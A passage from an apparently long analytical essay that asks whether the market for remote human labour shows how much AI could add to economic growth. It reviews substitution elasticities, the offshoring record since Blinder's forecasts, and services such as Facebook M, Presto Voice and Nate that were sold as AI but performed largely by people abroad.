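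If the economy gets more remote hours, it can switch some on-site staff from classrooms to online courses, where each on-site hour produces more. Each additional remote hour then adds a quarter of a course, exactly what an additional on-site hour would add. An economist who studied changes of this size would conclude that remote and on-site labour are perfect substitutes. But once there are 180 remote hours, all 60 on-site hours go into online courses. The economy then produces 60 courses, 2.4 times as many as at the start, and more remote labour adds nothing, so the elasticity of substitution has fallen from infinity to zero.

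Real economies have thousands of products that people don't treat as interchangeable, so the change would be more gradual. But the example still undermines any calculation that takes an elasticity from a change like the one in 2020 and applies it to a hundredfold increase.

The same doubt applies to Barnett's other source for a high σ. Remote jobs usually need education, so the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labour might be a fair proxy for the elasticity between remote and on-site work. A review of 682 published estimates found that most lay between 1 and 3, and that the true value might be nearer 4 after allowing for journals' tendency to publish lower estimates. But those estimates come from changes in the supply of educated workers that were tiny compared with an unlimited supply of remote labour. For the cautious value of 0.5, Barnett borrowed the elasticity between food and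 other goods, because hardly anything is as difficult to replace as food. That is a reasonable guess about households, but firms might find it even harder to replace on-site work with remote work.

### A labour force that doubles every year

Cunningham avoids the problem of on-site work by assuming that AI can do it too, using robots. The calculation starts with 100 million AGIs, each equal to one worker, and doubles their number every year. The starting figure is roughly the number of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 that Cunningham expects to exist in 2030. Cunningham reasons that if all the AGIs work in the United States, the country's effective labour force also roughly doubles each year.

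Labour then enters a Cobb-Douglas production function, which is the CES formula with an elasticity of 1, here between labour and capital. Labour has a share of two thirds:

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Cunningham writes that output would rise by a third each year. On these assumptions, doubling L would actually raise output by 59%, because 2^(2/3) is about 1.59. The mistake makes Cunningham's case look weaker than it is.

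Treating each doubling of the AGIs as a doubling of the workforce is another simplification, and it has the opposite effect. The United States already has about 170 million workers, so when the AGIs double from 100 million to 200 million, the combined workforce grows by 37%, from 270 million to 370 million, and output grows by 23%. Doubling the AGIs comes close to doubling the workforce only after they outnumber human workers several times over, a point they reach in about five years.

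Cunningham also expects capital to grow along with labour and output, so that "pretty soon" output doubles every year. Under the formula, growth approaches that rate over several years. Suppose the economy invests 20% of its output, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, and starts with capital worth two and a half years of output. If labour doubles every year from the start, output grows by 60% in the first year, 75% in the fifth and 92% in the ninth. Faster research would raise growth further, until land, energy or minerals ran short.

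Cunningham accounts for the decades firms take to adopt new technology by assuming a diffusion lag that is meant to be very conservative. Actual output closes half of its gap with potential output every 20 years, or about 3.4% of the gap each year. If potential output doubles every year, it reaches 32 times its starting level after five years. Cunningham argues that closing even 3.4% of such a wide gap each year is enough to bring actual output well above twice its starting level, after which it roughly doubles every year.

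If potential output doubles every year and the gap between actual and potential output closes continuously, actual output after five years is 2.3 times its starting level. In the long run it settles at about a twenty-first of its potential, which puts it only 4.4 years behind. If potential output instead grows by 59% a year, actual output takes a little over six years to double, compared with a little under five.

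These results depend on the assumption that adoption grows in proportion to the gap between actual and potential output. By the tenth year, potential output is about 1,000 times its starting level, and closing 3.4% of the gap means adding more than 30 times today's economy within a year. Firms would have to reorganise far faster than they ever have, although AGIs could presumably do much of the reorganising. If each use of AI instead arrived 20 years after it became possible, output would follow potential output with a 20-year delay, and AI would have no effect in the early years. Both assumptions could be described as "a 20-year lag". We can't tell from older technologies which is closer, because none of them doubled potential output every year.

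The calculation is also little help in estimating the effects of an AI that can do only remote work. In Barnett's cautious case, where nobody changes jobs, the first doubling of remote labour raises output by 20%. The next three doublings raise output to 1.34, 1.42 and 1.47 times its starting level, and further doublings add almost nothing. Cunningham accepts that such bottlenecks can exist, but replies that an AI held back by them is not yet AGI.

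### Weak links

The most detailed case for slow growth is *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026). They divide production into tasks, each of which either a machine or a person can do. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.3, so every task is essential and the scarcest ones, which they call "weak links", limit output.

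If AI did some tasks without limit and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for. With σ at 0.5, this is the ceiling from Barnett's cautious case. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer if σ were 0.5, and less than 1% richer at 0.3.

Jones and Tonetti then apply the formula to all cognitive tasks, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. They assume that these tasks account for half of all pay, or a third of GDP. They find that unlimited AI would raise GDP by 18% if σ is 0.3 (the formula gives 19%). GDP would rise by half if σ is 0.5, and more than triple if σ is 0.75.

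This is the closest result in the economic literature to the stand-in argument, but it supports the argument's conclusion for a different reason. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy would use an unlimited amount of remote labour, rather than relying on how little it buys today, and still find a small gain. They also hold the rest of the workforce fixed. If half of the displaced workers took other jobs, a σ of 0.3 in Barnett's set-up would give a gain of about 50%.

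Jones and Tonetti's main evidence for a low elasticity is a large body of research on capital and labour, which almost always finds values below 1. A review of that research argues for an average of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti reason that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because the measured figure includes the effect of machines taking over new tasks. They also note that although a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from around 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to 3%.

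The fall in that share suggests that σ is below 1, but not by itself that it is as low as 0.3. At that value, a 90% fall in the price of computing should have cut the share by about 80%. The price has fallen much further than that, yet the share fell by less than a third. Either σ is nearer to 1, or computers kept taking over new tasks quickly enough to make up most of the difference. The evidence is consistent with Jones and Tonetti's model because the model allows for new tasks, but it also shows how much depends on how quickly machines take over work that people used to do.

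Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of the tasks in US business in 1950 and about four fifths in 2023, taking over around 2% of the remaining human tasks each year. Growth came mainly from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If machines had been confined to their 1950 tasks, the economy would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that doesn't come from using more labour or capital.

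They obtained the record of automated tasks by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was by each decade. In the main estimate, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, but that minimum drops to 0.1 points if the true pace of automation was half the pace implied by ChatGPT's answers.

The model then projects growth under two assumptions. If AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved much faster, growth is close to 10% by 2040. In a newer run of that scenario, from the May slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), growth reaches 13%.

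Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about which work stays human. In the first, people keep 3% of tasks forever. In the second, machines eventually do everything. In the third, the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If the economy follows its past pattern, the three outcomes are indistinguishable for about 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines take over everything, but if a few essential tasks stay human, it eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In the version of the model that resembles the computer industry, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task still needs a person.

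So the models of Cunningham and of Jones and Tonetti behave alike once machines can do every task, but differ on the period before then and how long it will last. The treatment of this period is also the main complaint in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply by the pseudonymous blogger Bayesian Investor. Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and expects general-purpose robots to work as well as a typical person by about 2030. The blogger reads Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario as implying the 2040s or later, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

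Jones and Tonetti's examples of work likely to stay human for decades require different things of the worker. Rewiring a renovated building takes hands, while people already negotiate delicate business deals by video call. Running a kindergarten or helping a dementia patient through a confused night takes both hands and the trust of the people being helped. Good robots would be able to do the rewiring, but they might do little to automate kindergartens or dementia care.

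Another criticism, made by Coey (2026) in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, is that new ideas in the model improve all tasks together, whereas firms would have strong reasons to work on whichever task was holding them back. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, labour that grows with investment rather than population.

If AI can only work remotely, adding digital workers alone would change little, because they can't do physical jobs such as rewiring a building. Directed research could change more, because AI engineers might bring good robots sooner, as Christiano suggested. The ceiling of 18% assumes that on-site work stays as it is, which is reasonable for the first few years but doubtful after that. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) draws a related contrast in its literature survey between the weak-link papers and a model in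 which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough.

### Work the economy can grow without

Because Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity below 1, they have to treat every task as essential, including professional sport, another of their examples. But a shortage of footballers probably wouldn't hold back steel production. Restrepo deals with this by separating bottleneck work from supplementary work. Work is a bottleneck if output can keep growing without limit only if the amount or value of that work does too. Probable examples are growing food, producing energy, moving goods and doing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and possibly academic economics as examples.

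Restrepo's model assumes that AGI can do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. AI therefore eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. If only people did a certain kind of bottleneck work, its quantity would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, and its value would rise until automating it was worthwhile. Only supplementary work may stay exclusively human, and it doesn't hold back growth. A preference for human waiters or therapists would therefore affect who earns what, but would not slow the rest of the economy. Cunningham responds similarly to people who expect that preference to protect human jobs.

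Once AI can do every bottleneck task, people and computers add to each other's output instead of multiplying it. If the world's computers can do the work of 1 billion people, and there are 5 billion human workers, together they do the work of 6 billion people. Doubling the computers raises the total to 7 billion, a gain of 17%. When the computers can do the work of 64 billion people, doubling them raises the total by 93%. Output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power, and labour's share of income falls towards zero, even though total wages are higher than they were before AGI.

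Restrepo's model describes the long run and gives no dates, but it distinguishes two paths to that outcome. If computing power is scarce, firms automate a task only once they have enough of it to make automation worthwhile, so the change is gradual and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but the right methods are missing, firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how, and the workers who did it may suddenly lose income. A forecaster who looks only at the current price of remote labour would miss the second kind of change, because wage figures show no sign of it until an AI can do the task.

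*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds a timetable by assuming that physical work takes much more computation than cognitive work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking and handling objects, are often hard for machines. In the paper's example, AI takes over cognitive work after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. For the roughly 80 years in between, AI is in the same position as a remote worker, able to do cognitive work but not physical work, and human workers still earn around half of all income. The dates depend on illustrative figures for how much computation physical work needs, and would change a great deal if robots turned out to need less.

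## What happened when office work could be sent abroad

Since the 1990s, firms in rich countries have been able to hire educated people abroad to work by phone and internet, often for a small fraction of what the same work costs at home. This offshoring is the longest experience any economy has had with cheap remote human intelligence, so it is also the longest test of the stand-in argument.

### Blinder's forecast and the jobs that stayed

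In 2006 the Princeton economist Alan Blinder guessed that 42 to 56 million US jobs might be open to foreign competition, many of them in offices that had never faced it. He gave a more careful estimate in *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?* (Blinder 2009), for which he and a research assistant read government descriptions of 817 occupations and sorted them by where people have to do the work.

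| Class | Where people have to work | Examples | US jobs in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly offshorable | Anywhere | Programmers, data-entry staff | 8.2 million |
| Offshorable | With their work unit, which could move abroad | Factory workers, credit analysts | 20.7 million |
| Hard to offshore | With their work unit, which has to stay in the US | Shipping clerks, radio announcers | 8.8 million |
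| Non-offshorable | At a particular place in the US | Nurses, taxi drivers | 92.6 million |

The first two classes make up 22% of all jobs and the first three 29%. Blinder thought the true share would probably be in the upper half of that range after a decade or two of ordinary technical progress. The sorting relied on judgement, but other estimates were similar. Harvard business students who repeated the exercise got between 21% and 42%, and a household survey that Blinder ran with the economist Alan Krueger, *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* (2013), put the share at about 25%.

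Blinder's total includes jobs that cannot be done remotely. Almost all factory work is in the second class, because a whole factory can move abroad. Blinder also stressed that only a fraction of the offshorable jobs would leave.

*Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek 2019), written for Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, checked the forecast a decade later. Across 414 occupations, those that Blinder had rated most offshorable had grown neither faster nor slower than the rest. Even among the most exposed occupations, the losses were small. According to a newspaper account of the same research, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), 15 of 26 highly offshorable occupations had gained jobs and 11 had lost them, and together they had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years.

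Employment at home doesn't measure how much foreign labour firms bought, however, because an occupation can grow at home while it grows faster abroad. Wright (2013) studied US offshoring between 2001 and 2007 and found substantial job losses and gains, which roughly cancelled out. The features Blinder had used did help to predict which jobs would move. IZA World of Labor's review *Offshoring and the migration of jobs* attributes the gains to lower costs, which let firms that offshore expand and hire people at home, often for more complex work. A study of information technology, summarised by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2023), advises managers to treat foreign and American staff as complements. A country can therefore use a lot of cheap remote labour without losing jobs overall.

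Ozimek also found, more importantly for the stand-in argument, that working from home grew most in the occupations Blinder had rated most offshorable. Employers had discovered that people could do this work remotely, but they often gave it to people in the United States, who cost more. On Upwork, ratings and payment protection reduce the risk of hiring a stranger, yet American clients hired more freelancers from the United States than from any other country.

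This is evidence against the view that firms hire few people abroad because they have little remote work to offer. The firms had remote work and paid more to keep it in the country. The comparison is imperfect, because many of the domestic remote workers were presumably existing staff who had started working from home. But it suggests that employers are reluctant to hire foreign workers for some reason that might not apply to an AI.

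### The size of the trade

India's technology industry expected revenue of $315 billion in the year to March 2026 and had 5.95 million employees, according to Outlook Business' *Indian Tech Industry Revenues to Grow 6.1% to $315 Bn in FY26*. Business Standard's *IT services to cross 300 bn milestone in revenue for FY26* reports that exports made up $246 billion of this. The Philippine industry, which includes the country's call centres, earned $40.3 billion in 2025 with 1.89 million staff, according to *The Philippine IT-BPM Industry Overview* from its trade association, IBPAP. AMRO, which monitors economies in the region, put the industry's 2024 revenue at 8.2% of the country's GDP.

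These industries are much smaller relative to their customers' economies. If the roughly 170 million workers in the United States earn a round $70,000 a year on average, the country's wage bill is about $12 trillion. Indian exports and Philippine revenue together come to $286 billion. That is 2.4% of the wage bill, or about 5% of the wages for jobs people can do from home, which make up 46% of the total. The true shares are lower, because the two industries also sell to Europe and the rest of the world, and because their revenue covers offices and profits as well as pay. Including Poland, Mexico and other suppliers would raise the shares somewhat.

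These percentages understate how much work is sent abroad, because cheap labour takes up little of a budget. The two industries employ 7.8 million people, equivalent to nearly 5% of US workers, although some of the Indian workers serve Indian customers. The distortion would be far larger for AI, because firms that replace a dollar of labour with a few cents of AI could hand over a lot of work before their spending on it became noticeable.

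### Why Baldwin and Dingel expect little, and what could prove them wrong

In *Telemigration and development* (Baldwin and Dingel, 2021), Baldwin and Dingel tried to work out how much this trade might grow after firms learned to work remotely during the pandemic. "Telemigration" means working from home when home is in another country. They reproduce Blinder's four classes of jobs, but argue that the number of jobs that move will depend on how many foreigners have the skills and how far they are from the client in miles, language, law and culture, as well as on the nature of the jobs.

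They therefore use the gravity equation, with which economists predict trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them. In their data, a 1% increase in distance goes with about 0.7% less trade in business services. They then suppose that better technology has the same effect as cutting the distance by a quarter, which would put Bangalore about as far from Palo Alto as Taipei is. They find that exports would rise by about 18%. (Applying the elasticity exactly gives 23%.)

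To estimate the number of jobs, they divide the value of the trade by local wages. The United States bought about $11 billion of these services from India in 2019. At the average wage they use, a little over $2 an hour, that would pay 2.38 million workers. An 18% rise would therefore add about 420,000 jobs in India, which has a labour force of about half a billion. Brazil, China and Canada would each gain fewer than 70,000.

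The result is small mainly because the trade was small to begin with. The starting figure may be too low, since the category Baldwin and Dingel chose, "other business services", leaves out computer services, which India sells in large quantities. But they point out that even doubling or tripling the trade would not transform most poorer countries. Their equation also rules out sudden change, because it assumes that a 1% cut in costs always adds the same percentage to trade.

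They then describe a world in which that assumption fails. Suppose wages are four times as high in the rich country, and its workers are twice as productive at most office tasks. A task then costs half as much abroad, before counting the added cost of working at a distance. If distance multiplies the foreign cost by 2.1, firms keep everything at home. If better software lowers that multiple to 1.9, nearly all ordinary office tasks become cheaper abroad at once. Only tasks in which the rich country has a much larger productivity lead, such as advanced finance or engineering, stay at home.

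Baldwin and Dingel call this pattern a hockey stick because its graph is flat for most tasks and rises steeply for a few. They think it is plausible because most services change slowly, which gives poorer countries time to catch up evenly, but they have not tested it. If they are right, a forecaster could see years of low demand for foreign office workers and have no warning of what the next small improvement would do. The same would be true of an AI that was still slightly too expensive after including the cost of supervising it.

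Baldwin's public warnings fit the second model much better than the first. In November 2021, a month after the paper came out, Baldwin told people who can do their jobs from home to "be scared. Be very scared" (Thier, 2022, *Remote work could be the reason you don't have a job*). A column from about 2019, *Digital technology and telemigration*, had already predicted disruption for service workers in rich countries as faster networks arrived. The warnings and the estimate are logically compatible, since the warnings assume a large fall in the cost of distance, while the estimate assumes a modest one.

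### Since 2020

The shift to working from home has lasted. *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, by Hansen, Lambert and colleagues, traced it through nearly 600 million job advertisements in five English-speaking countries up to 2026. Offshoring has also grown, though more slowly than the warnings implied.

The best evidence comes from Revelio Labs' *American Companies Are Offshoring High-Paying, Remote-Friendly Jobs* (2025), which uses online professional profiles to track the staff of US companies around the world. Companies with employees both in the US and abroad had increased their foreign staff by 32% since 2019 and their US staff by 16.7%. In roles well suited to remote work, foreign staff grew by 49% and US staff by 34%. In other roles, both grew by 29%. This pattern is consistent with firms finding it easier to manage people abroad after learning to manage people who worked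 from home.

The total effect is still modest. The foreign share of these companies' workforce rose from about 27% in 2017 to just over 30% in 2024, and the rise has slowed since mid-2022. Some of the foreign employees serve foreign customers, so they aren't replacing anyone in the United States. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford economist Nick Bloom expected that around 15% of US service-support jobs, such as software development and customer service, could move overseas within the decade, which still has several years left.

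Revelio Labs also found that in jobs where foreign pay was around 10% lower relative to US pay, employment abroad grew about 13 percentage points faster than employment at home. Because this compares different jobs rather than testing the effect of lowering prices, other differences between the jobs could explain part of the result. Still, it suggests that firms buy considerably more remote labour when it is cheaper. Cunningham's former argument about online labour depended on the opposite being true.

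### Which obstacles an AI would share

Time zones are the easiest obstacle to judge, because an AI is available at any hour. For people, work that depends on conversation is harder when the other person is asleep, and Baldwin and Dingel find that time zone differences reduce trade in services.

Language is a big obstacle to sending office work abroad, because jobs that can be done remotely depend on it more than other jobs do. The US government's occupation survey scores the importance of each skill from 1 to 5, and command of English gets 4.96 for public relations specialists. Among EU and OECD countries, the effect of a shared language on services trade was more than twice as large in 2005–2019 as in the years before, while physical distance came to matter less. A language model that writes fluent English would avoid nearly all of this obstacle.

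A client who sends work to another continent has to write down what they want, and can't settle a doubtful point by walking over to someone's desk. Blinder notes that jobs are easier to offshore when employers can break them into simple routines, although firms also send out complex work such as statistical analysis. Work given to an AI would also need a specification, but an AI may return a first draft within minutes, so a misunderstanding wastes less time than it does with a team that replies the next morning.

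Beginners are the hardest workers to supervise remotely. Slashdot's *Remote Work, Not AI, Has Sidelined Recent College Graduates, Research Finds* describes research at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that companies are less likely to hire new graduates into occupations that people can do remotely. The researchers suspect that beginners learn less from colleagues they don't sit with, and Outsource Accelerator adds that staff received much less feedback when they worked apart. An AI new to a firm is at first in much the same position as those graduates.

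Baldwin and Dingel doubt that a public relations specialist in Hanoi could perfectly replace one in Seattle, because the job depends on social and cultural context. An AI model trained on huge amounts of American writing has most of the context that anyone has written down. But like the specialist in Hanoi, it lacks unwritten context, such as which local reporter the client fell out with last year.

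Countries with similar legal systems also trade more services with each other, presumably because contracts are easier to write and enforce. A firm can often buy AI from a supplier in its own country, which avoids a cross-border contract but not the problem of liability. Trust also remains an obstacle, because the firm still has to let an outside company handle its files.

Most of the obstacles specific to foreign workers would therefore not apply to an AI, but it would still face most of those that any new worker faces when working remotely. A better comparison might be a new employee who works from home in the same country, and employers use far more of these workers than workers abroad.

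### AI in the hands of foreign workers

Generative AI has started to lower some of the same obstacles for people. *Unexpected consequences of GenAI for globalisation* (Baldwin, 2024) describes an experiment with 100 American and 100 South African online professionals, half of each group using AI. Each person drafted an email, devised an advertising concept and analysed sales figures, and the researchers scored the answers with language-processing software. The Americans did better on every task, with or without AI. AI raised both groups' scores but raised the South Africans' more, so the gap narrowed.

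The researchers then paid other Americans to guess whether each answer came from a US worker or a foreign one. These guessers were right 60% of the time when the writer had not used AI, and no better than chance when the writer had. Wade, Baldwin and Bjerkan-Wade (2025) conclude from this in *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, that AI makes foreign remote workers more interchangeable with domestic ones.

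Random guessing would be right half the time, so even without AI most answers gave little sign of where the writer lived. The tasks were also short and came with complete instructions, and nobody had to know the client or keep working for the same one. The experiment therefore tested mainly language and polish, and left out most of the obstacles that both an AI and a foreign worker would face.

Evidence from a real market points the same way, but the effect is small. Wong (2025), in *Levelling the playing field*, describes a study by Cao and Li of freelancers on Upwork in the 11 months before and after the release of ChatGPT. The total earnings of non-native English speakers rose by 5.5% relative to native speakers. When Cao and Li repeated the test as if ChatGPT had come out 12 months earlier, they still found a relative rise of 3.2%. More than half of the apparent effect may therefore come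 from an existing trend, and Cao and Li warn that they could be overstating the role of AI.

Baldwin expects a "global tidal wave of talent" as the tools improve. His prediction assumes that generative AI helps workers but "does not work on its own", which was a reasonable description of most office use in 2024. AI agents now do many tasks by themselves, so the South African using AI has to compete with AI agents as well as with the American. Employers may switch between AI and overseas workers. ITPro's *Analysts warn AI layoffs could spark a new wave of offshoring* reports the research firm Forrester's forecast that companies that had cut staff in favour of AI would rehire in 2026, partly overseas.

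This also makes the stand-in argument harder to apply from now on, because the argument relies on AI not affecting how much firms use remote workers. If firms hire more people abroad because AI has made them better at their jobs, or fewer because AI has taken over their work, that hiring already reflects the effect it is supposed to predict.

### The limited supply of people

Employers could never hire an unlimited number of skilled foreigners at a fixed wage. Blinder mentioned reports in the 2000s that India was short of people with the skills its leading technology firms needed, and that wages were rising as a result. The amount of work that went abroad therefore depended on how many people could do it as well as how much firms wanted done.

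Rising foreign wages can greatly reduce how much more labour firms buy when it becomes cheaper to use. Suppose better software makes foreign labour 10% cheaper to use, and firms buy 2% more for each 1% fall in the total cost. If wages stay the same, firms buy about 20% more. If wages have to rise by 1% to attract each additional 1% of labour, the higher wages use up most of the saving, and firms buy only about 7% more. A forecaster who used the 7% to predict firms' demand for AI would greatly underestimate it, because the price of AI depends on chips and electricity rather than foreign wages.

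However, a shortage of suitable workers doesn't explain everything. Between 2016 and 2025, the Philippine industry increased its staff by 64%, while its revenue per worker rose only 7% before adjusting for inflation, from about $19,900 to $21,300. Revenue isn't the same as pay, and a weaker peso could hide some wage growth. But if the industry had been running out of suitable people, its foreign clients would probably have had to pay much more per worker. Clients could apparently have hired more people at the prices they were paying, and they didn't, so limited supply explains the modest use of Indian engineers better than the modest use of Philippine call-centre staff.

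## Services sold as AI but performed by people

Some workers in the Philippines and India have done jobs that American companies sold as the work of AI. These services are the closest thing to a direct test of the stand-in argument, because customers got human intelligence through an app or a microphone, much as they would get it from an AI. Customers didn't have to recruit or manage anyone abroad, which removed several obstacles to ordinary offshoring, though someone still had to pay the staff.

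### Two assistants with staff behind them

Facebook introduced an assistant called M in its Messenger app in 2015. Testers could type a request for M to book a restaurant or a flight, or to argue with their cable company. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* explains that software drafted each reply and a contractor either sent the draft or wrote a better one, which the software was supposed to learn from. Big Medium, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says people took over only when the algorithms failed. Neither source gives the share of the work that people did.

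According to Business Insider's *Facebook's new virtual assistant can do wonders*, a Facebook spokesperson counted "a few dozen" human trainers when M was open to a few hundred people. If that meant 40 trainers working 40 hours a week for 400 testers, each tester had four hours of staff time a week, which would cost $100 at $25 an hour. Trainers must have been idle for some of those hours, since M ran day and night, and they spent others on jokes, such as sending parrots to a rival news organisation.

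David Marcus, the head of Messenger, expected to employ "thousands" of trainers as M expanded. Messenger had 700 million users, so 5,000 trainers could have given each of them about one second a week. The plan therefore depended on software taking over almost everything, which M's leader, Laurent Landowski, later said might take "10 years or more". Facebook closed M in January 2018. The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018) reports that about 2,000 people had taken part in the trial. CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018) quotes the company as saying that it had learned a lot about what people expected of an assistant.

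M was free to its testers. Fin, a start-up that Sam Lessin and Andrew Kortina founded in 2015, charged for similar help and was open about using people. Its software stored each customer's preferences and passed tasks to suitable staff, who made the decisions and the phone calls. The founders described Fin as a "full human-equivalent assistant service" in *2 years in stealth, Facebook & Venmo execs launch Fin*, on Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products. They gave the price on the site as $1 a minute, or $60 an hour, normally with a minimum of $120 a month. The hourly price was more than twice what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed for a human assistant.

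Several people who tried Fin thought it cost too much. One got a $160 bill after Fin found and booked a private chef, which took eight emails and 20 minutes on the phone. Another cancelled a flower order after the estimated wait had grown from 95 minutes to ten hours and the charge had reached $38. The same customer then paid $18 more to have a brewery added to a list. But a member of Fin's own team used the service for about ten hours a week, which would cost an ordinary customer $600.

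Lessin recalls in *The Lessons of Fin for This Generation of 'AI Assistants'* that Fin had a few thousand users, mostly founders and investors in technology companies who "had more money than time". Many of them loved the service, but Fin could not expand it while keeping both good margins and good quality. The company dropped the assistant and sold software for managing customer-service staff instead. More than 50,000 of these workers were on the platform at its peak.

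### Taking orders and filling in checkout pages

Presto Automation sold restaurants Presto Voice, which took drive-through orders. According to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order by the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every customer's order in the version that Presto developed itself and installed from September 2022. Software turned the customer's speech into text for the worker to read, then read the confirmation back to the customer. In a more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, people still entered about 70% of orders.

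Presto had told investors that the product handled more than 95% of orders without intervention. It counted interventions by restaurant staff but not by the workers abroad. In January 2023 one executive complained internally that the AI was doing "NONE of the work". Presto accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

Presto later disclosed that restaurants using its own technology completed an average of 85% of orders without help from their staff. Staff therefore had to step in on about one order in seven, even though remote workers were already entering nearly all the orders. An AI as capable as those workers would probably do no better with the same text. It might do better if it could hear the customer directly, because speech recognition may have caused some of the errors.

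The SEC's order gives no price or sales figures for Presto Voice. The best indication of demand comes from an asset manager who examined the company in December 2022 and described the product as having one commercial deployment and bringing in a very small share of revenue. Most of Presto's revenue came from tablets for paying at the table, a business it later wound down, so the company's decline is weak evidence of how much restaurants wanted remote order-taking. Nasdaq suspended trading in its shares in August 2024. The following January, Presto (2025) announced that a group of investors had bought its assets and would continue the drive-through business privately.

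Nate, a shopping app, let users buy a product from any retailer's website with one tap. The app would choose the size, enter the address and pay. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI did this. In April 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre made the purchases by hand.

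The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) in a parallel civil case alleges that Saniger raised over $42 million between 2019 and 2022. According to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), Saniger claimed automation rates above 90% and kept engineers on standby to complete test purchases during demonstrations. The SEC's *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* also alleges that the app successfully completed fewer purchases than Saniger had told investors. These are allegations rather than court findings.

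None of these documents gives Nate's fee or the number of purchases. The hundreds of contractors suggest that shoppers used the service a fair amount, but investors' money could have paid the contractors whether or not shoppers valued it. At the Philippine outsourcing industry's revenue per worker, an hour of a contractor's time costs about $11, so if a purchase took five minutes, Nate would have had to charge roughly 90 cents to cover it. Charging that much would have tested whether shoppers valued the service enough to pay for a person's time.

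### The disputed figures for Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out lets shoppers take goods from the shelves and leave without stopping at a till. It uses cameras and sensors to track who took what, and the shopper gets a receipt afterwards. In April 2024 Amazon said it was removing the system from the 30 US grocery stores that used it, and many news outlets claimed in headlines that people in India had been doing the work.

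The claim came from a May 2023 article. The Information's *What’s Behind Headlines About Amazon’s 'Just Walk Out' Feature* (2024) restates its reporters' finding that in mid-2022 Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India whose jobs included labelling video to train the system and double-checking some transactions. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, also credits The Information with the figure that caused most of the controversy, about 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales, against a target of 20 to 50.

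Amazon called the reports "erroneous". It said staff label shopping data to improve the software and don't watch live video to produce receipts. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, gave more detail in an interview, *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech* (Del Rey, 2024). He said Amazon had labelled "a significant portion" of early transactions in its large stores, but not while the receipt was being prepared. People did check some purchases before the receipt went out, mainly when the software was unsure. Kumar called this a very small percentage but would not give a number, and said 700 in 1,000 "sounds high" even with the labelling included.

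The two accounts are compatible if most of the 700 reviews were labelling done after the sale. In that case, people were training the software more than doing its job, and Just Walk Out isn't comparable to Presto or Nate. Outsiders can't tell whether most reviews were labelling without the share that Kumar withheld. Kumar also gave reasons for the withdrawal unrelated to staff in India. He said that people on a large grocery trip want to see a running total, and that smart shopping carts show one and cost less than Just Walk Out, which needs sensors across the whole floor.

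### Weak demand or high cost

A service can close because too few people want it or because it costs too much to run, and cheaper AI would help only with the second problem. To tell which problem a service had, we need to know how much people use it when the price is low.

M comes closest to providing this, because it offered human help at no charge. But Facebook decided how many people could join, so the small number of testers doesn't measure demand, and Facebook's closing statement didn't mention how much they used M. If the trainers were reasonably busy, the staffing figures suggest that the testers used it a lot. Fin was at the other end of the price range. A few thousand people paid $60 an hour for it, and others left because of the bill. The two services had different users, so they can't be combined into a demand curve, but high cost explains both results better than weak demand does.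 This weakens the claim by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders that a tireless assistant would create little new demand.

The Presto and Nate cases don't show which of the two explanations is right, because investors were covering part of the cost and the public record doesn't show what customers paid or how much they bought. Neither does Just Walk Out, because its customers were buying shorter queues and nobody offered them the same thing at two prices.

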